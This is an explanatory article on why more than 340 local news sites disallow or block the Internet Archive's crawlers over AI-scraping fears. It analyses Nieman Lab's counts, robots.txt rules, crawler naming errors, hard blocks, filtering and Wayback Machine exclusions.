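# Why more than 340 local news sites block the Internet Archive over AI scraping

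## What are the Wayback Machine and robots.txt?

The Internet Archive ("the Archive") is a nonprofit research library in San Francisco. It collects books, films, music, television news, software and copies of web pages, which anyone can use for free. Its best-known service is the Wayback Machine, a website that shows saved copies of web pages as they looked on past dates.

The Archive began saving the web in 1996 and opened the collection to the public five years later, with a little over 100 terabytes of data from a dozen passes over the web, according to the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine General Information*. It launched the service, the Wayback Machine, at the University of California, Berkeley, in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Cybercultural's *2001* (2025), an article on the web's history, describes how the Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, demonstrated it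 there by calling up a White House page from September 1996. On that page, President Clinton declared preventing hijackings and terrorist attacks in the air a priority.

The collection passed one trillion web pages in October 2025. The Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025) credits this partly to some 200,000 donors. Edwards (2026), who manages the Archive's infrastructure, reports that it captures 800 million pages a day. The whole library, including the books and recordings, holds more than 210 petabytes (210,000 terabytes) of unique data.

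### From news story to snapshot

Suppose the *Millbrook Courier*, an invented newspaper in Ohio, publishes a story at 8:40 p.m. on Tuesday, March 3, 2026, reporting that the town council has voted 4–3 to close a fire station. The story has its own web address, and the paper's front page links to it.

Later that evening, one of the Archive's crawlers visits the newspaper's site. A crawler, or bot, is a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, and it finds new pages by following links on those it has already fetched. This one follows the front page's link to the fire station story and sends the newspaper's server much the same request that a reader's browser would send. The server returns the page. The crawler then requests the page's photographs and other files, and if it misses a photograph, the saved copy will have a gap where the picture should be. It cannot copy anything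 behind a password, and it will probably never find a page that nothing links to.

The Archive stores each copy of a page with the time of capture. This saved copy is called a snapshot, and its address combines the Wayback Machine's address, a 14-digit date code and the story's original address. The code gives the year, month, day, hour, minute and second. The Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine* gives the example 20000229123340, which stands for February 29, 2000, at 12:33:40. Archive-It, the Archive's subscription service for institutions that build their own web collections, reads these codes in Greenwich Mean Time. So if the crawler copied the *Courier*'s story at 10:15:07 p.m. on Tuesday in Ohio, the code would be 20260304031507, and the snapshot would carry Wednesday's date. It would appear in the Wayback Machine three to ten hours after the crawl.

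On Wednesday morning an editor learns that the vote was really 5–2 and corrects the story. The newspaper's site now shows only the corrected version. If a crawler visits the page again, the Archive adds a second snapshot and keeps the first.

Years later, the *Courier* has closed and its site is gone. A resident who still has the story's address types it into the Wayback Machine, which shows a calendar with a coloured dot on each day that has a capture. A blue dot means the server delivered the page normally, and an orange dot means it returned an error, such as "page not found". The resident picks March 4, 2026, and reads the story. Links on the saved page also work if the Archive copied the pages they lead to. If it has no copy from that day, the Wayback Machine opens the one closest in date. The resident can't search the text of the saved stories. The service's search finds only the home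 pages of sites, so a lost address can be hard to recover.

Hundreds of crawls feed the Wayback Machine every day, and readers can also save a single page with the Save Page Now feature. Neither guarantees a snapshot of any particular story.

### Crawlers and their names

Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to build their indexes, and a news site that wants readers from search generally has to let some of them in. A site tells crawlers apart by their user agent, the name each one gives when it requests a page.

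One company may run several crawlers under different names. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses GPTBot to collect pages that may be used to train its models, OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when a user's question calls for it. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, written for the journalism publication Nieman Lab, Deck and Tameez (2026) checked news sites for seven crawler names, including archive.org_bot, one of the names associated with the Archive.

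A user agent is just text, so the programmer who writes a crawler can give it a false name or the name of an ordinary browser. OpenAI publishes the network addresses its crawlers use, so a site's technicians can check whether a visitor with the name GPTBot really comes from OpenAI.

### How robots.txt works

A website's owner can post instructions for crawlers in a public text file named robots.txt. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, devised the format in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed Koster's site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), Koster's text from that June, preserved by The Web Robots Pages, describes problems that robots were causing at the time but does not mention copyright. Some robots swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others opened pages where a visit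 had side effects, such as casting a vote.

Search engines adopted the format, but for 28 years it had no official standing, and programmers interpreted its details differently. In September 2022, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) set out a common version. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9309.

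The *Courier*'s file might look like this:

```
# robots.txt for the Millbrook Courier
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

The first line is a comment for human readers, and crawlers skip anything after the # sign. The next two lines form a rule, in which "User-agent" names the crawler and "Disallow" gives the part of the site it should not visit. The rule covers every page whose path (the part of its address after the site's name) begins with the characters after "Disallow". Every path begins with a slash, so a single slash covers the whole site. The Archive's crawler should therefore fetch nothing from the *Courier* except robots.txt itself. The following pair of lines sets the same rule for GPTBot.

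The line "Allow: /" then opens the entire site to OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI treats its two settings as independent, so the *Courier*'s stories can appear in ChatGPT's search answers even though the paper objects to their use in training.

The asterisk in the last group stands for every crawler not named in the file, and the rule beneath it bars those crawlers only from the subscribers' pages. This rule would apply to Google's search crawler and to a new AI company's crawler. A publisher has to know a crawler's name to block it individually, so the new company's crawler could copy everything else on the site without breaking any instruction.

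Under the standard, a crawler follows the asterisk group only if no other group names it. OAI-SearchBot has its own group, so the rule about subscribers' pages doesn't apply to it, which the *Courier*'s webmaster may not have intended. The name archive.org_bot is also a small problem, because it contains a full stop, and Koster and colleagues permit only letters, hyphens and underscores in a crawler's name. How a crawler treats that line depends on how its programmers handle names outside the standard.

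If a site's server responds that there is no robots.txt file, a crawler may visit the whole site. If the server is down and can't respond, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits for the time being.

### Voluntary compliance

Those "mays" and "musts" bind only programmers who choose to follow the standard. Koster's 1994 text described the format as "not enforced by anybody". Under the 2022 version, crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The server does not check robots.txt before sending a page, so a crawler whose programmers ignored the file can still get the fire station story unless the publisher has separately set up the server to refuse that crawler.

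Koster and colleagues warn against relying on robots.txt to protect private pages. The file is public, so listing a private section in it reveals where that section is. They recommend real access controls, such as a password, for pages that need protection. A workshop report from the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) makes the same distinction for AI training. It lists robots.txt and terms of service among the ways publishers declare a preference, and paywalls among the active measures.

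Even organisations that publish their policies differ in how they treat robots.txt. OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person triggers each visit, and over the years the Internet Archive has changed how it treats the file.

The instructions can also be out of date. In January 2025, the IETF set up a group to work out a common way for publishers to state what AI developers may do with their pages (*Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers*, 2025). Kahle (2025), in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, urged the participants to keep AI rules out of robots.txt, partly because technicians often add a rule to solve a passing problem and never remove it. Kahle recalled a deputy librarian of Congress who could not get such a rule removed from a collection of public domain material on the Library of Congress's own site, although it went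 against the library's policy. Kahle runs one of the world's largest crawling operations and has an obvious interest in keeping the file weak. Still, the story is a reason to read any robots.txt file with care, because a Disallow line may remain after the decision behind it no longer applies.

AI companies have meanwhile moved towards the kind of addition that Kahle opposed. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would support a new robots.txt entry. Search Engine World reproduces the entry, which is a user-agent line with the name `__usage_ai-training`, followed by "Disallow: /". No crawler has that name. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that the entry concerns how companies use a site's content rather than whether their bots may visit. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have also pledged support, but Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI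 firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that publishers would still depend on the companies to honor it. In early November, OpenAI had not yet put the entry into effect, and sites still needed the GPTBot rule to opt out of its training.

### Why AI developers want news

Training data is the text an AI language model learns from. In the main stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Software compares the result with the actual next word and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. A single adjustment has almost no effect. Every sentence contains grammar, but a particular fact, such as who was sheriff of a rural county in 2014, may appear in only a handful of documents, so a developer who wants a model to cover such facts has to gather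 a huge amount of text. Today's training sets run to trillions of words, many of them from the web. Much web text is undated, repetitive or wrong, whereas a newspaper story has usually been edited, carries a date, and connects named people with places and events. Years of such stories from one town record how it changed, often in more detail than any other source.

The same stories are easier to collect when they are stored in one place and in a regular form. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes Robert Hahn, who heads business affairs and licensing at *The Guardian*, as saying that many AI businesses want "readily available, structured databases of content". Hahn's job is to sell rights to that content, so he has reason to emphasize its appeal. AI developers seldom disclose how much any one source adds to a model.

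Many publishers have already used robots.txt to object. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running survey by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, finds that about 38% of the sites it checks disallow GPTBot and about 41% disallow the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of the web in bulk. But a robots.txt file covers only the site that hosts it. Once the Archive holds a snapshot of the fire station story, the copy sits at the Archive's address, where the *Courier*'s rules have no effect. The designer Nick Heer noted, in a comment quoted in Nieman Lab's newsletter, that neither AI scrapers nor the Archive apply the original site's rules to the archived copy.

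Deck and Tameez counted 342 local news sites that now disallow at least one crawler name linked to the Internet Archive. Publishers say they fear that AI companies will take their stories from the Wayback Machine as training data. The Archive replies that it built the service for human readers and restricts automated access to it, and that every day of blocking leaves gaps in the public record.

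## What did Nieman Lab count, and what does the number mean?

The *Millbrook Courier*'s robots.txt disallows archive.org_bot, and that rule alone would put a real newspaper in Nieman Lab's count. Deck and Tameez counted 241 sites in their first analysis, *News publishers limit Internet Archive access due to AI scraping concerns*, published on January 28, 2026. In their second, published on May 20, they counted 382, including the 342 local ones.

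### The January count

For its January count, Nieman Lab used an existing list from homepages.news, an open-source archive of news sites run by the journalist Ben Welsh. Welsh explains in *Who blocks OpenAI, Google AI and Common Crawl?* that the system collects each site's robots.txt twice a day and keeps a running tally of sites that disallow AI crawlers. In an early version of the tally, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, 546 of 1,149 publishers (47.5%) had told OpenAI, Google's AI or Common Crawl to stop scanning their sites. By January 2026 the database held 1,167 sites, about three-quarters of them in the United States.

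Welsh's tally covered AI crawlers, so Deck and Tameez needed a separate list of the Archive's crawlers. The Archive didn't reply when they asked which ones it used, so they turned to Dark Visitors, a service that tracks the user agents of AI companies and other bot operators. It associated four names with the Archive (Archive-It, archive.org_bot, ia_archiver-web.archive.org and Special_archiver), but one of them later proved to be a mistake.

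The 241 sites that disallowed at least one of these names were in nine countries and made up 21% of the database. According to L4N14KE4's *AI Scraping Concerns Put the Web Archive at Risk*, a student's summary of the January article, 240 of them also disallowed Common Crawl, a better-known source of AI training data. Far fewer publishers had disallowed the Archive's bots than had objected to AI crawlers in Welsh's early tally.

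### How much of it was one company?

According to the January article, quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, 87% of the 241 sites belonged to USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), the largest newspaper company in the United States. The company's sites made up only 18% of Welsh's list.

The May article puts the company's share of the same 241 sites at "about 80%", or about 193 sites, while the January article's 87% works out to 210. USA Today Co. sites made up 18% of the 1,167 in the database, which is also 210, so the January figure implies that practically all of them disallowed the Archive. The May figure implies that about 17 did not. The January article also reports that every Gannett-owned outlet in the dataset disallowed the same two names, archive.org_bot and ia_archiver-web.archive.org, which fits the higher figure much better. "About 80%" looks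 like loose rounding or a slip.

The 18% figure is rounded and could mean anything from 205 to 215 sites, so "nearly all" is safer than "all".

Without the company's papers, the January result falls to about 31 blocking sites out of roughly 957, or about 3%. Most of the blocking came from that one company, which added the same two names to its papers' robots.txt files during 2025. Welsh's database contained some 210 of those papers. A reader who saw only the headline figure might have wrongly concluded that a fifth of news publishers had turned against the Archive.

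### The May count

By May, Deck and Tameez had found another 141 sites. They found some in Welsh's database and others by opening robots.txt files themselves. They had also confirmed that a crawler called Heritrix belonged to the Archive, so they added that name and two variations to the original four.

| | January 28, 2026 | May 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that disallow at least one name | 241 | 382 |
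| Source of the sites | Welsh's database of 1,167 | Welsh's database, plus sites checked by hand |
| Names included | Archive-It, archive.org_bot, ia_archiver-web.archive.org, Special_archiver | The same four, plus Heritrix, My-heritrix-crawler and heritrix/3.3.0 |
| Countries | 9 | 10 |

About 355 of the sites in the May total, or 93%, are in the United States, which leaves roughly 27 elsewhere. *Fighting AI training*, an article from the German technology publisher heise, names *El País* in Spain and *Le Monde* in France, and notes that no German site was on the list.

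Many of the 382 belong to five companies, which Deck and Tameez place among the seven largest local news publishers in the country:

- USA Today Co.
- McClatchy, whose papers include the *Miami Herald*
- Advance Local, which runs regional sites such as NJ.com and Cleveland.com
- MediaNews Group, publisher of *The Denver Post*
- Tribune Publishing, publisher of the *Chicago Tribune*

The last two are both subsidiaries of Alden Global Capital, a hedge fund, so the five chains come down to four owners.

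The May article has no breakdown by chain, but USA Today Co.'s share can be roughly estimated. Knibbs (2026) reports in the *WIRED* story *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* that the company runs its namesake paper and more than 200 other outlets. If "more than 200" means close to 210, the January count already included nearly all of the company's sites, and most of the 141 additions must have come from other owners. Those owners' sites would then have gone from about 31 in January to about 170 in May. The May figure would be too high if the company has many sites that Welsh's database lacks. Still, the estimate suggests that the second analysis mainly added evidence about other publishers, since the January count had very largely covered one company.

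### Why 59% is not a growth rate

The count rose 59%, from 241 to 382, but that is not necessarily how fast blocking spread. heise interpreted it that way, reporting that the number of sites blocking the Wayback Machine had grown by more than 50 percent between January and May.

The list of crawler names and the set of sites checked both changed between the January and May counts, so a site could be among the 141 additions without having started blocking in that period. A newspaper in Welsh's database that disallowed Heritrix in 2019 and never changed its robots.txt again would have been counted in May but not in January, because Heritrix wasn't yet on the list. A newspaper outside the database that disallowed archive.org_bot in December 2025 was already blocking the Archive's crawler by the first count, but it would have been included only once someone checked its robots.txt by hand.

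Some of the rise is surely real. Deck and Tameez, who examined the files, write that the number of sites blocking the Archive continued to grow over those months. But calculating a growth rate would require checking the same 1,167 sites for the same four names a second time and reporting both results. Welsh's system collects the files twice a day, so the data for that comparison should exist.

The hand-checked sites also make it impossible to express the May count as a share of the list. In January, a reader could divide 241 by 1,167 to get that share. Dividing May's 382 by 1,167 gives 33%, but that figure is meaningless because an unknown number of the 382 sites were never on the list.

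The May count of 382 sites seems to be the latest as of early December. The Internet Archive's help pages include a reading list on the dispute, last updated on June 26, 2026, and its final entry is the May article. Robots.txt files are easy to edit, so some of those sites may have dropped their rules since May, and other sites may have added them.

### Websites, publishers and the rest of local news

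Both analyses count websites. Nieman Lab's headline calls them "local news outlets", which is reasonable because most belong to a newspaper with its own name and town. But the 342 sites don't represent 342 separate editorial decisions. At USA Today Co., the same pair of names appears across some 210 sites, which suggests that the head office made the decision. A chain that manages its websites centrally can change hundreds of robots.txt files as easily as one. This makes no difference to a historian of a city such as Des Moines, because the local paper has the rule either way. But the number of owners, which is much smaller than the number of sites, is a better measure of how widely the news business shares the worry about AI scraping. A single company could also quickly take about 210 sites off the list.

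Deck and Tameez say their data doesn't include every local news outlet in the United States, which still has thousands of local papers and news sites. Some that they didn't check probably disallow the Archive too. Others have no rule against it, and a small independent paper may not have anyone on staff who has ever opened its robots.txt file. The 342 is best read as a minimum for May 2026. We can't tell from it what fraction of local journalism the rules cover, partly because a small-town weekly counts the same as the *Chicago Tribune*.

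Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a report by a company that sells web-scraping tools, examined 100 newspaper sites and found that 21% named an archive or research crawler in robots.txt. That is the same percentage as in the January analysis, but it is only a loose check, because Zyte's category includes crawlers unrelated to the Internet Archive and a site can name a crawler in order to let it in.

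### Disallowing is not the same as blocking

Nieman Lab counted sites based on their robots.txt rules. Compliance with these rules is voluntary, so a rule doesn't establish that the Archive has stopped saving a site's pages, and nobody tested whether new snapshots were still appearing for all 382. Deck and Tameez carefully write that publishers are "limiting" access, or "at least attempting to limit" it. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) is less careful, because its headline presents the attempt as a result.

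The method can also miss publishers that restrict the Archive. *The Guardian* has kept its articles out of the Archive's API (the interface through which programs request data in bulk) and filtered them from the Wayback Machine, but according to Knibbs it does not block the crawler, so a search of robots.txt files would not find these restrictions. *The New York Times* blocks the Archive's crawlers at its own servers, and the search would have missed it too if it hadn't also added archive.org_bot to its robots.txt at the end of 2025.

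The January analysis also seems to leave out sites that bar all crawlers with an asterisk rule, because it counted sites that "explicitly disallow" one of the Archive's crawlers and an asterisk rule doesn't name them. This probably affects few newspapers, as Zyte found a blanket rule at only 3% of the sites it examined.

### Which crawlers belong to the Archive?

A blocking rule has no effect if the publisher gets the crawler's name wrong. Publishers have made this mistake with the Archive's crawlers, which affects how reliable the published counts are.

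In May, Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that the service does not use three names that publishers and journalists often attribute to it: ia_archiver, ia_archiverbot and ia_archiver-web.archive.org. Graham is in a position to know, and he has no obvious motive to mislead anyone, since the correction helps publishers who want to block the Archive do so effectively.

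For many years ia_archiver was the crawler of Alexa Internet, a web-traffic company that Kahle co-founded and later sold to Amazon. Alexa gave the Archive the data it crawled, which came to more than 3 petabytes between 1996 and the end of 2020, according to The Intercept (2023). During that time, a publisher who blocked ia_archiver could keep pages from reaching the Wayback Machine by that route. As late as 2015 the Wayback Machine's instructions told site owners to use robots.txt to stay out, and *The Washington Post* was among the news sites that disallowed ia_archiver. A rule against that name may therefore be older than ChatGPT and have nothing to do with AI. Deck and Tameez did not include plain ia_archiver in either analysis, so these older rules do not affect their counts.

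Nieman Lab did include ia_archiver-web.archive.org. The name is easily mistaken for one of the Archive's crawlers because websites and internet forums had long listed it as a Wayback Machine user agent, and it ends in the service's actual web address. After Graham's correction, Nieman Lab kept it in the dataset, reasoning that publishers who disallow it believe they are blocking the Archive. That is reasonable for measuring what publishers want, but not for measuring which sites disallow the Archive's actual crawlers, because a site that disallowed only this name would still count among the 382.

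All 210 or so USA Today Co. sites would stay in the count if the mistaken name came off the list, because each also disallows archive.org_bot, which is not among the names Graham disowned. The other 170 or so sites are less certain. Most of them may well disallow a genuine name too, but the published total combines all seven names and doesn't separate out the sites that were counted only because of the wrong one.

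Heritrix is crawling software that the Archive developed and gives away, and several national libraries use it for their own collections. A rule against Heritrix can therefore block those libraries' crawlers as well as the Archive's, and the publisher who wrote it may have had another institution in mind.

### The count of 23 major sites

The naming problem is more serious for another widely repeated figure. In April 2026, Knibbs reported that 23 major news sites were blocking ia_archiverbot, which the story described as "commonly used by the Internet Archive for the Wayback project". The number came from Originality AI, a startup that sells software for detecting AI-written text. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, describes an earlier Originality AI tracker that used the Wayback Machine to follow how many of the world's 1,000 most popular websites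 blocked AI crawlers.

*Forbes* reported on the analysis a day later. Sircar's *Major News Sites Block Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to Deter AI Scrapers* named CNN, *The New York Times* and Reuters among the sites.

If Graham is right, Originality AI counted rules against a crawler that the Wayback Machine does not use. The 23 rules are decent evidence that people at large news organizations wanted to keep the Archive out, but on their own they don't show that any of the 23 sites blocked the Archive's real crawlers. Some certainly did by other means, including *The New York Times*. Others may have had only the ineffective rule, and the count would have missed a major site that disallowed archive.org_bot but not ia_archiverbot. The figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of major sites that block the Archive.

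The 23 organizations are not all included in Nieman Lab's total, although Fortune (2026) reported that they were "among the 241 sites" in the January analysis. Deck and Tameez checked for four bot names in January, and ia_archiverbot was not one of them. A site whose only rule was against ia_archiverbot would therefore be one of the 23 but not one of the 241. The lists must overlap to some extent, since *The New York Times* had rules against both ia_archiverbot and archive.org_bot, but nobody has published by how much.

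*Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition* (Sandlin, 2026), published on Boing Boing on June 8, still repeated the figure of 23 and described ia_archiverbot as the crawler the Archive uses for the Wayback Machine. Nieman Lab had printed Graham's correction nearly three weeks earlier.

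## How do the blocks work, and do they stop pages from being saved?

The robots.txt Disallow lines that Nieman Lab counted are the mildest of four measures that publishers use against the Archive. The others are a hard block at the publisher's own servers, filtering within the Archive's services, and exclusion, in which the Archive hides a site's snapshots from the public. A robots.txt rule or a hard block applies when the crawler visits, so it can affect only future copies. Filtering and exclusion change what the public can see of the copies the Archive already holds.

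| Measure | Case | New snapshots | Old snapshots | What a Wayback Machine reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallow in robots.txt | USA Today Co. sites | Stop only if the Archive obeys the file, and its present practice is undocumented | Stay visible | Older stories, perhaps newer ones |
| Hard block | *The New York Times* | The Archive's crawlers get no pages | Stay visible | Older stories, few or no new ones |
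| API removal and filtering | *The Guardian* | The crawler can still collect pages | Articles drop out of the API and the address search | Homepages and topic pages, but articles are hard to find |
| Exclusion | *Des Moines Register* | Invisible, if the Archive makes any | Invisible | A notice of exclusion |

### Does the Archive obey robots.txt?

Until 2017, a site's robots.txt file had more power over the Wayback Machine than the standard was meant to give it. The software developer Ed Summers wrote on the blog inkdroid in April 2017 that the crawler checked the file to decide what to copy, and the Wayback Machine checked it again to decide which stored copies to show.

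The second check made the rules retroactive. Boston College Law Library's *Using Archived Web Content in Your Research* gives the example of a page that the Archive copied in 2015, when the site's robots.txt allowed it. If the crawler returned in 2016 and found a rule against it, the 2015 copy also disappeared from public view. A later owner of the web address could also trigger this. When a newspaper closed and a dealer bought its web address, the dealer often put up a placeholder page with a robots.txt file that blocked all crawlers, and all of the newspaper's archived pages disappeared from the Wayback Machine.

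The Internet Archive's April 2017 blog post *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* says the Archive received complaints about such cases almost daily. It also argues that site owners write these rules for search engines. A cooking site may keep the print versions of its recipes out of Google because they duplicate other pages, but an archive wants the duplicates too. A few months earlier, the Archive had stopped consulting robots.txt when crawling or displaying US government and military sites, and it reported no trouble. For all other sites, the post says only that the Archive was "looking to do this more broadly."

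The Intercept and the law library treat this as a decision covering every site, but the sentence is only a statement of intent. In the comments under the post, Graham told site owners they could always email the Archive to have pages removed and to stop future crawling. So email was apparently meant to replace robots.txt, though Graham gave no date for the change.

A Disallow line no longer seems to hide old snapshots in the Wayback Machine. All the USA Today Co. sites in Nieman Lab's data disallow the same two names, but only some of them return a notice of exclusion there. If a Disallow line still hid old snapshots, they all would. Similarly, *The New York Times* disallowed ia_archiver in 2021, but two years later The Intercept noted only that "certain Times stories" were missing.

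It is much harder to establish whether the crawler still obeys robots.txt. The Internet Archive's help page lists robots.txt among the reasons a site may be missing, and it advises owners who want to be included to make sure their rules don't turn crawlers away. But the same answer recommends installing the Alexa toolbar, and Alexa Internet shut down in 2022, so at least part of the page is years out of date. Known Agents' *What is archive.org_bot?*, an entry in a bot analytics company's registry, marks the crawler as expected to follow robots.txt, but the company doesn't present this as the result of a test. The Internet Archive's FAQ on the publishers' blocks, updated in June 2026, doesn't mention robots.txt.

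The only clear policy on robots.txt is for Archive-It. Its standard crawler respects the file by default, and a second one, Brozzler, respects most rules but ignores those that cover images and style sheets within a page. Subscribing libraries can also set the crawler to ignore the file. Archive-It's crawler uses the name archive.org_bot, and Known Agents lists the same name for the Wayback Machine's crawler. A newspaper that disallows archive.org_bot could therefore block one visit under that name but still have its pages copied on another because a university library had chosen to override the rule.

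The Archive's current practice for ordinary news sites is undocumented. The rules on the 342 local sites may have ended regular crawling of those papers, or they may have changed little. The Archive could settle the question by stating its practice.

Some publishers now use the file to disallow every bot except those they list. Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, has done this since May 2026 (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The *Journal*'s list of exceptions has more than 60 names, including search engines and three OpenAI bots. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now disallow bots by default. Such a rule also covers the Archive's crawler unless the publisher makes an exception for it.

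### Hard blocks

With a hard block, the crawler's operator can't choose whether to comply. The publisher's server, or the network company that handles its traffic, checks each request against a list before sending anything. The check may look at the user agent, which is text the crawler sends with its request. Known Agents gives an example from the Archive's crawler that contains "archive.org_bot" and the address of a page about the crawler, and a server can refuse any request that includes "archive.org_bot". The check may instead look at the network address the request comes from, which is harder to disguise. Either way, the crawler typically receives an error code, such as 403 for "forbidden", instead of the story.

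*The New York Times* confirmed to Nieman Lab in January 2026 that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, as quoted by Techdirt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that March that the *Times* had begun using technical measures beyond robots.txt "in recent months", which suggests it started around late 2025. The *Financial Times* blocks any bot that tries to scrape its paywalled stories, including the Archive's, according to a Nieman Lab report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The magazine publisher People Inc. has hard-blocked bots by default since the start of 2026, and Deck reports that the number it turned away rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000 when it adopted the policy.

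A working hard block stops the Archive's own crawlers from saving new snapshots. Older snapshots remain, so a reader should see no change when looking up a *Times* story from 2019, but may find no snapshots of one from 2026.

The operator of a blocked crawler could evade the block by changing the crawler's name and IP addresses. Deck notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, has used such "stealth crawlers" to get around robots.txt. There is no public evidence that the Archive does this, and its crawler's user agent includes a link to the Archive's website, so the crawler is easy to block.

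In a 2017 inkdroid post, Summers warned that if the Archive ignored robots.txt, sites that objected would block its network addresses, and decisions about what to archive would move into parts of the web's infrastructure that outsiders can't see. The *Times* says its motive is AI scraping, so the Archive's change of policy may have had little to do with the paper's block. But Summers was right that these decisions would be harder to see. Unlike a rule in robots.txt, a hard block leaves no public trace unless the publisher confirms it or someone tests it, so nobody knows how many local papers have one.

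### What *The Guardian* filters

*The Guardian* lets the Archive's crawler save its pages but limits access to the saved copies. It has withdrawn its content from the API and filtered its articles out of the Wayback Machine's "URLs interface", as the January article calls it. Its regional homepages, topic pages and other landing pages stay visible. The newspaper is working with the Archive, which has to make these changes on its own systems.

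The two steps affect different users. Removal from the API mainly affects anyone who wants thousands of articles at once. *The Guardian*'s Robert Hahn regarded the API as the real danger and called the Wayback Machine itself "less risky", because its data is less neatly structured. The filter affects individual readers. The Wayback Machine can list every address it has saved from a site, and "URLs interface" probably refers to that list. If so, a reader with an article's exact address might still be able to open the snapshot, but a reader browsing for it would not find it. Knibbs describes archived articles as "harder" for regular people to reach, which fits this reading but doesn't confirm it.

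Since the crawler can still visit, the Archive may well be storing *Guardian* articles that the public can't easily find. Neither organization has said publicly whether it is. If it is, the filter does far less damage to the long-term record than a hard block, because the Archive can lift it later and make the stored articles available. A story that no crawler copied may be lost permanently once the publisher edits or deletes it.

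### Exclusion

In January, a search for the *Des Moines Register*'s address in the Wayback Machine returned the message "Sorry. This URL has been excluded from the Wayback Machine." The *Register* is a USA Today Co. paper, and the January article treats the exclusion as a stronger step that some of the company's sites have taken in addition to their robots.txt rules. The exclusion applies to old pages as well as new ones, so a story the Archive copied in 2008 is as inaccessible as one from last week.

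To request an exclusion, a site's owner emails the Internet Archive with the web addresses, the period to exclude and the dates they controlled the site. The ownership dates matter because a dealer who bought the address would have no claim over pages from before the purchase. Staff review each request and don't promise to grant it. Because requests specify addresses and dates, an exclusion can cover a single story. The Intercept suspected that the *Times* had used the process selectively, which would explain the handful of missing articles.

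The Internet Archive was excluding pages from the Wayback Machine long before the dispute over AI. In an early statement, it said that it may remove pages without notice when an author or publisher doesn't want them there, and that it had removed material after lawyers for the Church of Scientology asserted ownership of it.

Exclusion from the Wayback Machine can also be reversed. Volunteers record such cases in Archive Team's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine/Former exclusions*. The technology site Tom's Hardware came back at some point between August 2022 and August 2023. By February 2024, xenu.net, a site critical of Scientology and the earliest exclusion the volunteers know of, had also come back. However, one software site that had existed since at least 2014 reappeared with no snapshots from before 2021, and the volunteers think it highly likely that the Archive had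 removed the earlier ones. The *Register*'s old snapshots could presumably reappear if its owner changed its mind, though not necessarily all of them.

### Saving a page by hand

If the crawler has missed a story, a reader can try Save Page Now. The Internet Archive (2019) described a rebuilt version that can also store a screenshot and save every page linked in a forwarded email.

Save Page Now fetches a new copy of the page instead of uploading the one on the reader's screen. This matters when a site blocks the Archive. Suppose a resident of Millbrook has the fire station story open at home and pastes its address into the form. The Archive's server first sends the *Courier* a quick request to check that the page is online. If the *Courier*'s server responds normally, the Archive opens the page in a browser on its own machines, scrolls through it so that the images load, and stores the result.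 All of these requests come from the Archive's network addresses, not the resident's.

A newspaper that blocks those addresses therefore blocks the manual save too. *Save Page Now 2 Public API Docs Draft* (Banos, 2022), the documentation for programmers who use the feature, gives this as one possible reason why a person who can see a page receives the error "Live page is not available": the site has blocked the Archive's addresses in general. The site may also have been down for a few seconds, or many people may have been saving its pages at once and set off its defenses. The Archive stores the result of the check for ten minutes, so an immediate second attempt doesn't show whether the page is still unavailable. A server that refuses only the name archive.org_bot might let the save through if Save Page Now's browser uses a different name.

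The documentation doesn't mention robots.txt. Perhaps Save Page Now ignores it because a person has asked for the page, which is how OpenAI justifies its treatment of ChatGPT-User, but the Archive hasn't published such a rule. Manual saving may well work on a site that blocks the Archive only with a Disallow line. On an excluded site, a new copy would presumably be hidden, like the old ones.

The ordinary form does not add the address to any future crawl. Programmers can save pages in bulk. According to Banos, as of April 2022 each account could make up to 100,000 captures a day, with up to 12 running at a time and no more than ten a day of the same address. One option also saves up to 100 of the pages that a given page links to. A volunteer could, in principle, run a small program every evening to save the *Courier*'s front page and most of the day's stories, but somebody would have to do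 this for each paper for years.

### Why a fall in snapshots doesn't prove a block

No one seems to have published a count of any of these publishers' snapshots before and after a block, which would be the obvious way to find out what the blocks do. The closest figures are from 2025, and they are easy to misread as evidence of blocking.

Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*, counted how often the Wayback Machine had saved the homepages of 100 major news sites. Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine's Snapshotting Operations Are Undergoing a 'Breakdown'* (2025) quotes the results. From January 1 to May 15 there were 1.2 million snapshots. From May 17 to October 1, a period of almost the same length, there were 148,628, a fall of 87%. (By coincidence, 87% is also the share of blocking sites that Nieman Lab attributed to USA Today Co. in January 2026.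 The two figures are unrelated.)

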